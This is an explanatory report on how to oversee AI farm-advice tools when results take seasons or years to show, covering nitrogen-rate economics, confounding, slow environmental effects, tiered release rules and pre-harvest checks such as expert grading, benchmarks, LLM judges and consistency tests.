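# Overseeing AI Recommendations When Outcomes Take Seasons or Years to Appear

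## What makes farm advice slow to judge

Agricultural decision support is software that recommends an action, or supplies a forecast to help choose one, and leaves the decision to the farmer. The decision may be how much fertilizer to spread, when to sow, or whether to spray against a pest. Governments and universities have long given this kind of advice through human advisers, known as extension agents, but many countries have far too few of them. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, puts the ratio at about one public agent for every 1,150 farmers in India and about one for every 5,000 in Kenya. AI systems now answer some of the questions that farmers have no agent to ask.

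The ground truth for farm advice, meaning the real outcome used to judge it, is usually a harvest that comes months later. A programmer, by comparison, can run AI-written code and see within minutes whether it works. Even after the harvest, the advice is hard to judge because the weather also strongly affects the result, and nobody sees the harvest that different advice would have produced.

### AI advisers in use in 2026

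N-FACT, a tool from Iowa State University, estimates how much nitrogen fertilizer a field of maize (corn, in the United States) needs. The user enters the location, crop rotation, rainfall over the growing season, nitrate left in the soil after the last harvest, planting date, and prices of maize and nitrogen. According to Iowa State University's *Iowa Nitrogen Initiative*, the tool combines a computer simulation of the growing crop with results from more than 1,000 trials on Iowa farms since 2022, and gives a range of fertilizer rates with probabilities. About 8,000 people used it in 2025, according to Iowa Corn's *2026 June Stewardship Advocate* (2026). Farmers have to guess the rainfall, because most of the season's rain has yet to fall when they use the tool. The project's director said in Iowa Farm Bureau's *N-FACT helps Iowa farmers optimize nitrogen use* that there are "hundreds more"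 inputs the tool still lacks.

Seasonal forecasts leave farmers to decide what to do. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers up to four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago, whose researchers evaluated the candidate models. In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own model. According to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026), it covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one union territory, and produces a new forecast every Wednesday. Outlook Business gives its error margin as around four days. Anyone can check the forecast within weeks, when the rain comes or fails to come, but the decision a farmer bases on it takes longer to judge. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more lucrative crops in 2025 because the forecast made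 him confident that the season would be long enough. An accurate date for the first rains does not show whether the switch paid.

Farmers can ask chatbots questions by voice, text or photograph and get answers in their own language. FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, had over 1 million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil by February 2026, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). MahaVISTAAR, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, passed 3 million downloads within a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Both search a collection of trusted sources for relevant material and use generative AI to turn it into an answer. Some answers are general and others are very specific. Sharma, in *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*, contrasts telling a farmer to apply fertilizer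 with telling one to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses. A chatbot that recommends a specific dose does the same job as N-FACT, and its answer is just as hard to check.

Chatbot developers get their feedback well before any harvest. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and star ratings, which the team used to decide what content to improve. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* cites an outside evaluation in which around 60% of active users acted on the advice and 91% felt more confident in their decisions. Neither figure measures whether the crops did better, since a farmer can act confidently on a wrong dose. Gakhar, Koo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work on rice in India in *Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI*, and called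 the gap between technical capability and validated impact for farmers one of the most consequential in the field.

### The response curve and the optimal rate

One farmer and one number are enough to show where the difficulty comes from. The field, the curve and the prices here are invented.

A farmer asks a tool how much nitrogen to put on a field of maize. Yield rises with each kilogram of nitrogen, but by a little less each time, until more nitrogen adds nothing. The yield response curve is the relation between the amount of an input applied and the yield it produces on a given field in a given season. For this field and this season, suppose it is

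yield = 5,000 + 50N − 0.125N²

where N is the nitrogen applied and both quantities are in kilograms per hectare. Without fertilizer the field yields 5,000 kg, fed by nitrogen already in the soil. The curve peaks at N = 200, where the yield is 10,000 kg.

The farmer is after profit, though, and profit peaks earlier. The optimal rate is the input rate that gives the highest profit; agronomists call it the economically optimal rate. At that rate the last kilogram of nitrogen brings in grain worth exactly what the kilogram cost. Grain sells at $0.16 per kg and nitrogen costs $0.90 per kg. The slope of the curve, 50 − 0.25N, is the extra grain from one more kilogram of nitrogen, so the condition is

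0.16 × (50 − 0.25N) = 0.90

Dividing by 0.16 gives 50 − 0.25N = 5.625, so N = 177.5 kg/ha. At that rate, the yield is 5,000 + 8,875 − 3,938 = 9,937 kg/ha, or about 9.9 tonnes. Raising the rate to 200 kg/ha would add 63 kg of grain per hectare, worth about half the cost of the extra nitrogen.

Three lines of algebra are enough to find the right answer from the curve, but nobody has the curve when the farmer asks, because it depends on the season ahead.

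### From the advice to the harvest

Suppose the tool recommends 177.5 kg/ha, which is exactly right, and the farmer follows it. How would anyone find out that it was right?

The first difficulty in judging farm advice is delay, the time between a recommendation and the outcome that could show it to be right or wrong. In the Iowa Nitrogen Initiative's trials, farmers apply nitrogen when they normally would. Iowa Corn reports that in 2025 they applied it in the autumn before planting in 44% of trials, in spring before planting in 13%, and during the growing season in 43%. Iowa farmers harvest maize in autumn, so the result of nitrogen applied the previous autumn takes most of a year to appear, and the result of nitrogen applied to the growing crop still takes months. By then the farmer can't take the nitrogen back. A farmer who alternates maize with soybeans gets one maize result from a given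 field every two years.

Even when the result arrives, noise makes it hard to interpret. Noise is variation in the outcome from causes unrelated to who received which advice, such as rain, pests or a patch of poor soil. For nitrogen, one of the biggest causes is the soil, where microbes turn organic matter into nitrogen that plants can use. In many Iowa fields they supply well over 110 kg/ha during a season, according to Iowa State University Extension's *How Much Nitrogen Are Iowa Soils Supplying This Year?* (2026). Warmth and moisture speed them up, so the weather can change the optimal fertilizer rate after the farmer has acted on the advice. Converted from pounds per acre, the average optimal rate in the Iowa trials was 220 kg/ha in 2023, 253 in 2024 and 192 in 2025. The average yield was about 14.3 tonnes per hectare in both 2023 and 2025, although the optimal rates for those years differed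 by 28 kg/ha. Iowa Corn suggests that warm, wet weather in the middle of the 2025 season released more soil nitrogen and so reduced the need for fertilizer. Agronomists reading a single year's data have to account for this kind of season effect, the part of a result that is due to one year's weather, pests or prices and is shared by all farms in that year.

If the season on the invented field turns out warm and wet, and the soil supplies an extra 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare that the crop uses just as it uses fertilizer, the optimal rate falls from 177.5 to 137.5 kg/ha. The farmer, who has already spread 177.5, harvests 9,962 kg/ha, slightly more than the 9,937 kg that the same rate would have produced in the expected season, so the yield is misleadingly higher in a year when the advice was wrong. Prices add uncertainty too, because the farmer buys nitrogen months before selling grain. If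 grain sold for $0.12 instead of $0.16, the optimal rate in the expected season would have been 170 kg/ha.

Iowa State University estimates that the optimal nitrogen rate varies by more than 100% from field to field as well as from year to year. The Manure Scoop's *What do Iowa Nitrogen Innovative on-farm trials say about optimal N rate* (2026) analyzed nearly 500 of the Iowa trials and found that region, year and the yield reached at the optimal rate explained only 26% of the variation in that rate. An adviser would have even less information, because the yield isn't known until harvest. However, the analysis was simple and did not include measurements of soil nitrate or rainfall, so some of the remaining variation may be predictable.

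Suppose the weather is exactly as expected and the harvest comes in at 9,937 kg/ha. The farmer still cannot tell whether 177.5 kg/ha was the right nitrogen rate, because that would require knowing what the same field would have yielded in the same season under different advice. On this curve, 222.5 kg/ha would also have produced 9,937 kg/ha, because the two rates are equally far on either side of the peak. A farmer who followed that worse advice would have bought 45 kg more nitrogen per hectare for the same yield, and could not have detected the waste from the harvest.

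The idea of the counterfactual entered statistics through crop trials. Splawa-Neyman, in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, a Polish paper of 1923 that Dabrowska and Speed later translated, imagined a table of the yield each crop variety would give on each plot of land, with a row for each plot and a column for each variety. The experimenter can sow only one variety on a plot, and so sees only one cell in each row. The missing cells also affect a trial's margin of error, which depends on how closely the yields of two varieties on the same plot are correlated. No one can observe that correlation directly, and Neyman advised assuming that it is perfect, at the risk of overstating the error. With nitrogen rates in place of varieties, the same table describes the position of the maize farmer, who has one row and sees one cell of it.

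Claims about the benefit of an advisory tool depend on what would have happened under different advice, which farmers don't get to observe. The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative estimates, in a flyer for the state legislature, that Iowa farmers could together save $432 million a year by applying N-FACT's rates instead of those from an older method. The estimate is based on trials that applied different rates to parts of the same field, which is about as close as anyone can get to observing what a field would have yielded at another rate. A farmer who applies one rate to a whole field has no such comparison.

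A farmer can still compare neighbors who use a tool with neighbors who don't, but the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Such differences are called confounding. Comparing more farms tends to average out noise but not confounding, because confounding biases every comparison in the same direction.

Crop rotation can bias a comparison between a tool's users and non-users. The Manure Scoop found that in the Iowa trials, maize that followed soybeans yielded 19 bushels per acre (about 1,190 kg/ha) more than maize that followed maize. Suppose that 80% of a tool's users grow their maize after soybeans and only 50% of non-users do. The users' average yield will then be nearly 360 kg/ha higher (30% of 1,190), even if the tool's advice is worthless. On the invented field, a farmer would have to raise the nitrogen rate from about 142 to 177.5 kg/ha to gain as much. The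 bias can also run the other way. People often consult a chatbot because something is eating their crop, and a comparison of yields could then make good advice look harmful. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits Virtual Agronomist, an AI adviser serving over 350,000 plots in seven African countries, with yield increases of 1.6 times. The size of that figure matters less than which farms the users' farms were compared with.

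Tsoumas, Giannarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Digital Agriculture Recommendations with Causal Inference*, tried to address confounding openly. They had built a tool that rated each day for sowing cotton, and a farmers' cooperative used it in 2021. They wanted to compare the average yield if every farmer sowed on a top-rated day with the average if every farmer sowed on some other day, but their data showed which fields were actually sown on which days. Soil moisture was a confounder because it affects both sowing and sprouting, so they adjusted for it with a satellite measurement. They had no measure of skill, which could also confound the comparison because a good farmer may choose better sowing days and also irrigate and fertilize better. They argued that the cooperative's members shared machinery and routines so closely that differences in skill could not affect the yield.

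On that assumption, sowing on a recommended day raised yields by 12% to 17%. The assumption is reasonable for a small cooperative, but the estimate depends heavily on it. If the better farmers did sow on the better days, some of the gain was due to them rather than the tool. A randomized experiment would have removed this doubt, but Tsoumas and colleagues note that such experiments on digital farm tools are rare because they are expensive, slow and can put a farmer's crop at risk.

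### Other fields with the same difficulty

Doctors, lenders and foresters all work under some version of these conditions. It may take years to learn whether a drug prevents strokes, each patient follows only one course of treatment, and doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest people, who then do worse than others for reasons unrelated to the drug. A lender waits years to see whether a borrower repays, a recession can cause good loans to default along with bad ones, and the lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Foresters who recommend thinning a young stand may retire before anyone fells it. Maize growers have one advantage over most of them, because they can plant a field every year and, with some extra work, treat its two halves differently under the same weather.

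## Deciding which outcomes count and when each can be seen

Before testing advice, an overseer has to decide which of its effects to look at, and the harvest is only one of them. Suppose the maize farmer asks a chatbot for a full-season plan. It recommends a herbicide, 177.5 kg/ha of nitrogen, and seed engineered to kill rootworms, the beetle larvae that eat maize roots. The effects appear at very different times, and some fall on people other than the farmer.

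| Outcome | When someone can see it | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbicide damage to the maize | Days to a few weeks | The farmer | Sometimes, by resowing early in the season |
| Yield and profit | Harvest, up to a year after the advice | The farmer | Not for that season, but the farmer can change the rate for the next crop |
| Soil nitrogen and acidity | Several years or more | The farmer and whoever farms the land next | Usually, with fertilizer or lime |
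| Rootworms that survive the engineered seed | About six years in the United States | All maize growers in the area | Probably not |
| Nitrate in streams and groundwater | A few years to several decades | People downstream | Slowly |

Herbicide damage is the easiest of these outcomes to check because leaves turn yellow or twist soon after spraying. A farmer can spray one corner first and look for damage before treating the rest of the field.

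### Soil fertility and pest resistance

Some of the fertilizer that a crop leaves behind joins the soil's organic matter and feeds later crops. Vonk, Hijbeek and colleagues (2022), in *The legacy effect of synthetic N fertiliser*, measured this in nine cereal experiments in Europe and the United States that had run for 38 years on average. Researchers measured first-season uptake by labeling one season's fertilizer with a rare nitrogen isotope or by stopping fertilizer on a small part of a plot for a year. Crops took up 43.8% of the nitrogen in the season it was applied. Long-term uptake, calculated by comparison with plots that received no nitrogen throughout the experiment, was 66.0%.

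This matters most when a tool recommends using less nitrogen. The crop can use some nitrogen left from earlier years, so the first harvests understate the yield the cut will eventually lose. The effect is probably small for a modest cut. The experiments compared fertilized plots with plots that received no nitrogen, and Vonk and colleagues cite Scandinavian trials in which past rates had little effect on the crop compared with the current rate.

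Fertilizers based on urea or ammonium also make soil more acidic. This usually happens slowly enough that farmers can track it with a soil test every few years and correct it with lime.

Pest resistance also takes years to appear, and it is much harder to correct. Rootworm-resistant maize makes a toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. The toxin kills susceptible insects and leaves resistant ones to breed. Scientists introduced the seed in 2003, and field studies have reported resistant rootworms since 2009, according to Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers' profits* (2025). One of the researchers, Christina DiFonzo, calls the loss irreversible. In *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, Carrière and Tabashnik (2023) count at least 26 cases of resistance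 making Bt crops less effective, across 11 pest species and seven countries. In theory, resistance can fade if it handicaps insects unexposed to the toxin. But the handicap averaged only 14% where resistance had become a practical problem, compared with 30% where it had not, so resistance seems less likely to fade where it is already hurting farmers.

Farmers would have seen part of the mistake in their own accounts. Between 2014 and 2016, rootworms reduced yields by about 2,980 kg/ha in the western Corn Belt but only 530 kg/ha in the eastern part, where more farmers rotate their crops. Growers in both areas used the engineered seed to a similar extent, so many in the east were paying for protection they didn't need. Beckwith, in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*, puts the cost of this overuse to US farmers at $1.6 billion. No farmer's accounts show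 the harm to neighbors. David Hennessy, an economist who worked on the study, points out that each grower ignores the resistance they create for everyone else.

### Nitrate in streams and groundwater

Nitrate is a form of nitrogen that dissolves easily in water and washes out of the soil. Some of it runs quickly through buried drainage pipes into streams, and some seeps into groundwater and surfaces decades later.

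Walnut Creek in Iowa has one of the longest records of how a stream responds when its source of nitrate shrinks. A wildlife refuge there began turning cropland into prairie in 1995, had planted most of it by the mid-2000s, and has now converted nearly 1,700 hectares. *Watershed‐scale effects of tallgrass prairie reconstruction* (Anderson, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 years of measurements from above and below the refuge. The flow-weighted nitrate concentration in water from the refuge's part of the basin fell by 0.131 mg per litre each year, about twice the rate in the farmland upstream. It was still falling at much the same pace long after most of the prairie was in place. Groundwater may explain this, since it takes about 10 years on average to reach the creek and more than 50 along some paths.

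Anderson and colleagues warn that studies of less than five years are probably too short to detect a change across a whole basin. They were looking for the effect of converting almost half of the lower basin to prairie. A much smaller change, such as one advisory tool lowering some farmers' rates by 30 kg/ha, could not be detected in the creek.

Researchers disagree about how long rivers generally take to respond to a fall in nitrogen inputs. Van Meter, Van Cappellen and Basu (2018) modeled the Mississippi basin in *Legacy nitrogen may prevent achievement of water quality goals*. They concluded that the river would need decades to reach its targets even if farms used nitrogen with 100% efficiency, because so much is already stored in the basin. In a published reply, Ballard and colleagues (2019) fitted simple statistical models to the same river records. Models that added up nitrogen inputs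 over periods of 4 to 28 years matched the records at least as well as the original model did. Inputs had mostly risen or held steady, and without a lasting fall, it was impossible to determine from the records how quickly the river responds to one.

In *Accounting for legacy nitrogen stores does not improve the accuracy*, Carleton and Sabo (2025) tested six models on 254 river sites across the United States. The simplest model, which left out stored nitrogen, did best at 60% of the sites after a penalty for complexity. This is fairly weak evidence against long delays, because the surplus nitrogen on farmland changes so little from year to year that Carleton and Sabo could not rule out delays of up to about a decade. They also cite a small British catchment with an average delay of 37 years.

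The delay seems to depend heavily on the land. Ballard and colleagues note that cropland with drainage pipes appears to respond within a few years, so an overseer would do better to use local measurements than a single national figure. Even field measurements can lag. *Field-scale monitoring of nitrate leaching in agriculture* reports that fertilizer cuts in 2019/2020 had little effect on leaching, probably because the soil still held plenty of organic nitrogen. Good advice can therefore look useless for years. *Managing nitrogen legacies to accelerate water quality improvement*, by Basu, Van Meter and colleagues, gives stored nitrogen as one reason billions of dollars of conservation spending have done so little for water quality.

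### Why profit changes little near the optimal rate

The farmer learns the season's profit long before anyone can see a change in the river, but profit is not very sensitive to the nitrogen rate. At the optimal rate, the last kilogram of nitrogen earns only about what it costs, so applying a little more or less barely changes profit.

On the invented field, the profit lost per hectare is

loss = $0.02 × (error in kg/ha)²

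where 0.02 is the grain price, 0.16, multiplied by the 0.125 in the yield response curve. An error of 30 kg/ha costs $18 per hectare, about 1.3% of what the farmer has left from selling the grain after paying for nitrogen. Doubling the error to 60 kg/ha quadruples the loss to $72.

| Nitrogen applied | Yield | Change in yield | Profit lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 117.5 kg/ha (60 too little) | 9,149 kg/ha | −7.9% | $72/ha |
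| 147.5 kg/ha (30 too little) | 9,655 kg/ha | −2.8% | $18/ha |
| 177.5 kg/ha (optimal) | 9,937 kg/ha | 0 | 0 |
| 207.5 kg/ha (30 too much) | 9,993 kg/ha | +0.6% | $18/ha |
| 237.5 kg/ha (60 too much) | 9,824 kg/ha | −1.1% | $72/ha |

The economist David Pannell thinks his profession has badly neglected this flatness. In *Flat Earth Economics* (2006), he argued that even large departures from the best decision often make little difference to the payoff, so information that refines the decision is often worth little. His essay *Thinking like an economist 24* (2006) gives an example from Western Australia, where the most profitable amount of lime for one acidic soil was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but anything from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes came within 5% of the maximum profit.

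Recent British trials support him. ADAS, an agricultural consultancy, divided fields on 11 farms into small plots with different nitrogen rates and worked out the best rate for each plot. Within a single field of oilseed rape, the best rates differed by more than 200 kg/ha. But Adamson (2026), in *Re-thinking 'the why' with variable rate N*, reports that giving every plot its own best rate would have added only about £10/ha over the best single rate for the field. ADAS calculated those rates from the plots' measured responses, so a tool that had to predict them would presumably have gained less. Mark Tucker of the fertilizer company Yara considers a benefit of 3–4% more realistic. Part of the disagreement may come from using the best single rate as the baseline, because few farmers know that rate for a field. The ADAS researchers found that getting close to it brought most of the benefit.

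The response to nitrogen is flat only over a limited range of rates, and farmers who add extra as insurance can go well beyond it. Nafziger, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *The MRTN approach to making nitrogen rate recommendations*, analyzed 284 maize trials in central Illinois, where the optimal rate ranged from 47 to 309 kg/ha. To be 95% sure of applying enough, a farmer would have to use almost 270 kg/ha. At the prices they assumed, this would earn about $129/ha less, after paying for the nitrogen, than the 170 kg/ha that gave the best average return.

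The flat curve means a tool can be somewhat wrong without doing a farmer much harm, but it also makes the error hard for an overseer to find. A trial that compares profits would need many plots to detect a difference of $18/ha among much larger differences due to soil and weather.

### The farmer and the people downstream

Applying 60 kg/ha too little nitrogen costs the farmer $72, the same as applying 60 kg/ha too much. Too little loses $126 of grain but saves $54 on fertilizer, while too much loses $18 of grain and adds $54 in fertilizer. A farmer who looks only at yield would probably notice the 7.9% drop from applying too little, but could easily blame the 1.1% drop from applying too much on the weather. Applying 30 kg/ha too much even raises the yield. Farmers who judge a tool by yield will therefore complain when its rates are too low but be content when they are too high.

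People downstream care about the nitrogen that leaves the field. The extra 30 kg/ha of nitrogen produces 56 kg more grain. *Managing soil N for productivity and sustainability* (Xin, Nepal and colleagues, 2025) gives the nitrogen content of grain as about 1.6%, so the extra grain contains only about 1 kg of nitrogen. The other 29 kg stays in the soil and the rest of the plant or escapes into air and water. Xin and colleagues report substantial nitrate leaching in the Midwest even at the optimal rate, especially from sandy soils. The nitrate contaminates drinking water and feeds the "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, where the water has too little oxygen for much marine life.

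The farmer and the people downstream can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same advice. Lowering the rate from 177.5 to 147.5 kg/ha would cost the farmer $18 per hectare, and people downstream might think the reduction is well worth that cost. Pannell likewise writes in *The economics of nitrogen in agriculture* that moderate cuts required by regulation cost farmers little, while ambitious ones can be extremely expensive.

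An overseer can include both interests in one calculation by adding a penalty for excess nitrogen. Nafziger and colleagues doubled the cost of any nitrogen applied beyond each trial's optimal rate, which lowered their recommended rate by 15 kg/ha. They acknowledged that it is unclear how to set such a penalty. Trials can measure how much applying less nitrogen costs the farmer, but someone still has to decide how much clean water downstream is worth.

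### Sorting advice before release

Nobody can wait decades to release a fertilizer tool, so an overseer has to decide in advance how much evidence each kind of advice needs. The amount should depend on how soon a mistake would show, whether anyone could undo it, and how many farms would have followed the advice by then.

The overseer should first split a plan into separate recommendations, because a herbicide dose and a choice of seed need different evidence. For each recommendation, the overseer should list the possible outcomes and when each would appear, then find the slowest one that could do serious harm and estimate how many times farmers will follow the advice before it appears. A tool with 8,000 users a year, about as many as N-FACT had in 2025, could recommend rootworm-resistant seed 48,000 times in the six years before anyone reported resistance.

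The number of farms a recommendation reaches matters even when each farm's loss is small. If 8,000 farmers each spread 30 kg/ha too much nitrogen on 100 hectares, each would lose $1,800, which many might never notice. Together they would spread 24,000 tonnes more nitrogen than needed.

The classes below are one reasonable way to set the requirements. Advice that will reach very many farms before its first results appear should also meet the requirements of the next row down.

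| Kind of advice | Example | Evidence needed before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes show quickly and are easy to undo | A reminder to check a field for weeds | Specialists review a sample of answers |
| Mistakes show quickly but are hard to undo | A herbicide and its dose | Specialists test answers against product labels, and software blocks any dose above the legal limit |
| Mistakes show at harvest, and farmers can change course next season | A nitrogen rate | Trials on farms like those of the users, in more than one season |
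| Mistakes take years to show or are hard to undo, and they harm other people | Rootworm-resistant seed, or a large increase in nitrogen | Long-term data from similar areas, proof of need on each farm (such as insect counts), a specialist's approval, and funding for long-term monitoring |

The flat profit curve for nitrogen allows a finer rule. If the usual local rate is about right, a tool that stays within 30 kg/ha of it puts at most about $18/ha at risk on a field like the invented one. An overseer could let a limited number of farms use such a tool while trials continue, and hold back larger changes until the trials support them. An increase should need stronger evidence than a cut of the same size, because both put the same amount of the farmer's money at risk but only the increase sends more nitrate downstream. A tool that recommends cuts year after year should also call for regular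 soil tests, since the first few harvests may not show that the soil is being depleted.

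## Checking AI advice before any harvest

Field trials take at least a season, but an overseer can find many mistakes in AI advice before anyone plants. The overseer can have specialists read the answers, use software to compare the answers with one another, and test forecasting models on past seasons. These checks cost far less than a trial, but they don't show what the advice does to a real crop.

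### Grading by specialists and benchmarks

The simplest check requires only a specialist and a list of questions. Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes a test in which two staff members asked eight large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, ten questions about growing cucumbers. One staff member rated the answers by comparing them with the advice she would have given. Gemini Free and Grok3 did relatively well, but some other models gave answers that could have done harm under local conditions. The test was informal, and with only one rater it is hard to tell a bad answer from a difference of opinion.

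In a similar test for GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four weed scientists put 24 questions to four chatbots and graded each answer from 0 to 3. Overall scores ran from 51% to 60%. The chatbots did worst on herbicide labels, where the three general ones scored 19% to 33% and ExtensionBot, which draws on university extension material, scored 43%. Old versions of labels circulate online, but only the one on the jug applies. DeepSeek's answer to another question was that metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweed. The two herbicides act on weeds in the same way, so the pigweed may well survive metribuzin too, and a farmer who followed the advice would have found out only after spraying.

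Specialists catch such errors because they already know the right answer. The maize farmer's question is harder for them because they don't have the season's yield response curve either. They would immediately reject a rate of 400 kg/ha, but could not confidently choose between 150 and 180 kg/ha.

Grading by hand is also slow, so developers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. AI AgriBench, from a consortium led by the University of Illinois, has 416 questions. A language model drafted questions and answers from university extension publications, and more than 20 agronomists reviewed 951 of the drafts to select the good ones. Three language models then grade each system's answers from 0 to 100 on accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness, and no model grades its own answers. Several systems scored above 95% for accuracy, and more than half scored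 above 90%.

Memorization probably doesn't explain these scores. Models did about as well on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, which most of the models could not have seen in training. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, the consortium also keeps the questions confidential so that developers cannot tune their systems to answer them.

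However, the benchmark measures general knowledge. It currently leaves out seed and product choices and any decision that depends on a farm's own data. One sample question is how to work out the right amount of nitrogen from the soil's biological activity, and the model answer begins with a soil test. This advice is sound, but a system could give it and still recommend a bad nitrogen rate once the test results came back.

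AI AgriBench's scores are much higher than GROW's, and the reason is unclear. Its models may be newer, its questions easier or its graders more generous. Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues surveyed benchmarks for farm advice and found no widely accepted way to assess these tools.

Even a correct answer can fail to reach the farmer. *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues), an article from CGIAR, the international network of farm research centers, recommends evaluating advice at three levels. The first is the model and the quality of its answers. The second is the whole system, including whether farmers can use and understand it, and the third is the process around it, such as who handles risks and when human experts step in. In one example from the article, testers at the nonprofit Precision Development found a problem that no question benchmark would have revealed. Farmers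 were tapping the text labels in an app instead of the buttons, so they had trouble finding prices, temperatures and the choice of language.

### What agreement between graders proves

An overseer who uses language models to grade advice needs to know whether they grade as specialists would. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote recommendations for a Japanese rice farm from a statistical analysis of 28 fields over three years, then revised them ten times, running new analyses each time. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility. They saw the versions in random order and did not know which came first.

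The crop scientists' average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three revisions, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The language models' average rose from 4.78 to 6.21 after four revisions, then fell to 5.18 after ten. The two groups ranked the versions fairly similarly, with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.90 on the different criteria, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the language models scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher. An overseer who released anything with an average above 5 would have accepted the final version on the language models' scores, although the crop scientists rated it the worst.

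Individual language models also varied widely in how closely they agreed with the crop scientists. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the version each model rated highest with the one the scientists rated highest, on seven criteria and their average. Gemini 3.0 Pro's choice was within one revision of the scientists' on seven of these eight scores. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was that close on only one. The researchers suggest first testing several models against experts and excluding any from the same family as the model that wrote the advice.

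Agreement between the two groups doesn't prove that the advice was good. Both gave the later versions higher marks for cost, although the farm's data contained no costs or prices. The criterion was whether the advice dealt with costs, so the graders were not exactly wrong, but they rewarded economic reasoning that the data couldn't support. Both groups also preferred specific advice, such as keeping paddy water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods, to vague advice about managing water. A precise figure is more useful if it is right, but nobody tested the advice in a field.

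Graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so a second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone likely to make different ones. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. The two models shared at least 159 errors across 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors had been independent. The figure may differ for farm questions, but the risk is similar for models that learned from the same extension bulletins, and perhaps for agronomists who did too.

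### Consistency checks

An overseer can catch some mistakes without knowing the right answer. If a tool recommends more nitrogen after the price of nitrogen rises, and nothing else has changed, its recommendations before and after the increase can't both be right.

This is true of every field, whatever its yield response curve. Let Y(N) be the yield at rate N and p the price of grain. Suppose N₁ is the most profitable rate when nitrogen costs c₁, and N₂ is the most profitable when it costs c₂, a higher price. Each rate must do at least as well as the other at its own price:

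pY(N₁) − c₁N₁ ≥ pY(N₂) − c₁N₂

pY(N₂) − c₂N₂ ≥ pY(N₁) − c₂N₁

Adding the two lines cancels the yields and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0. Since c₂ is higher than c₁, N₂ cannot be higher than N₁.

The same approach gives several checks for a fertilizer tool. The last column shows the right answers for the invented field, where the optimal rate is 177.5 kg/ha.

| Change to the question | What the recommended rate should do | Right answer on the invented field |
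| --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen rises from $0.90 to $1.20 per kg | Fall or stay the same | 170 kg/ha |
| The prices of grain and nitrogen both double | Stay the same | 177.5 kg/ha |
| The soil will supply 40 kg/ha more nitrogen | Fall or stay the same | 137.5 kg/ha |
| The farmer wants the answer in pounds per acre | Stay the same after conversion | 158 lb/acre |
| The farmer words the question differently | Stay the same | 177.5 kg/ha |

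Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for AI systems whose answers people cannot judge. They described it as a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used since 1998 on programs whose correct output nobody knows. Among other systems, they tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain positions should not affect who is winning, yet in rare cases it changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. A deliberate search for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so an overseer should test a tool on the questions most likely to produce contradictions as well as on typical ones.

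The consistency of forecasts can also give an early idea of which forecaster is more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of check on language models that forecast news events. In one, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. If a model gives a 60% chance that the rains arrive by 20 June, and a 50% chance of a good harvest if they do, it should give a 30% chance of both. Models that broke this rule less often tended to forecast better, with a correlation above 0.9, but some of the other checks were poor predictors of accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became no more accurate.

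Rewording a question is the easiest check to run, but some of the failures it finds aren't real. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models, which failed 18% of the tests on average. Researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 62% were real. The others were false alarms, because rewording can change a question's meaning and two different answers can both be acceptable. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the failures before counting them against a tool.

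*AgriRegion* (2025), which describes a farm-advice system, reports that translating questions into German and back changed the system's average scores by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reassuring, but an average can stay the same while some farmers get better answers and others get worse ones. An overseer should also compare the recommended doses for each question before and after translation.

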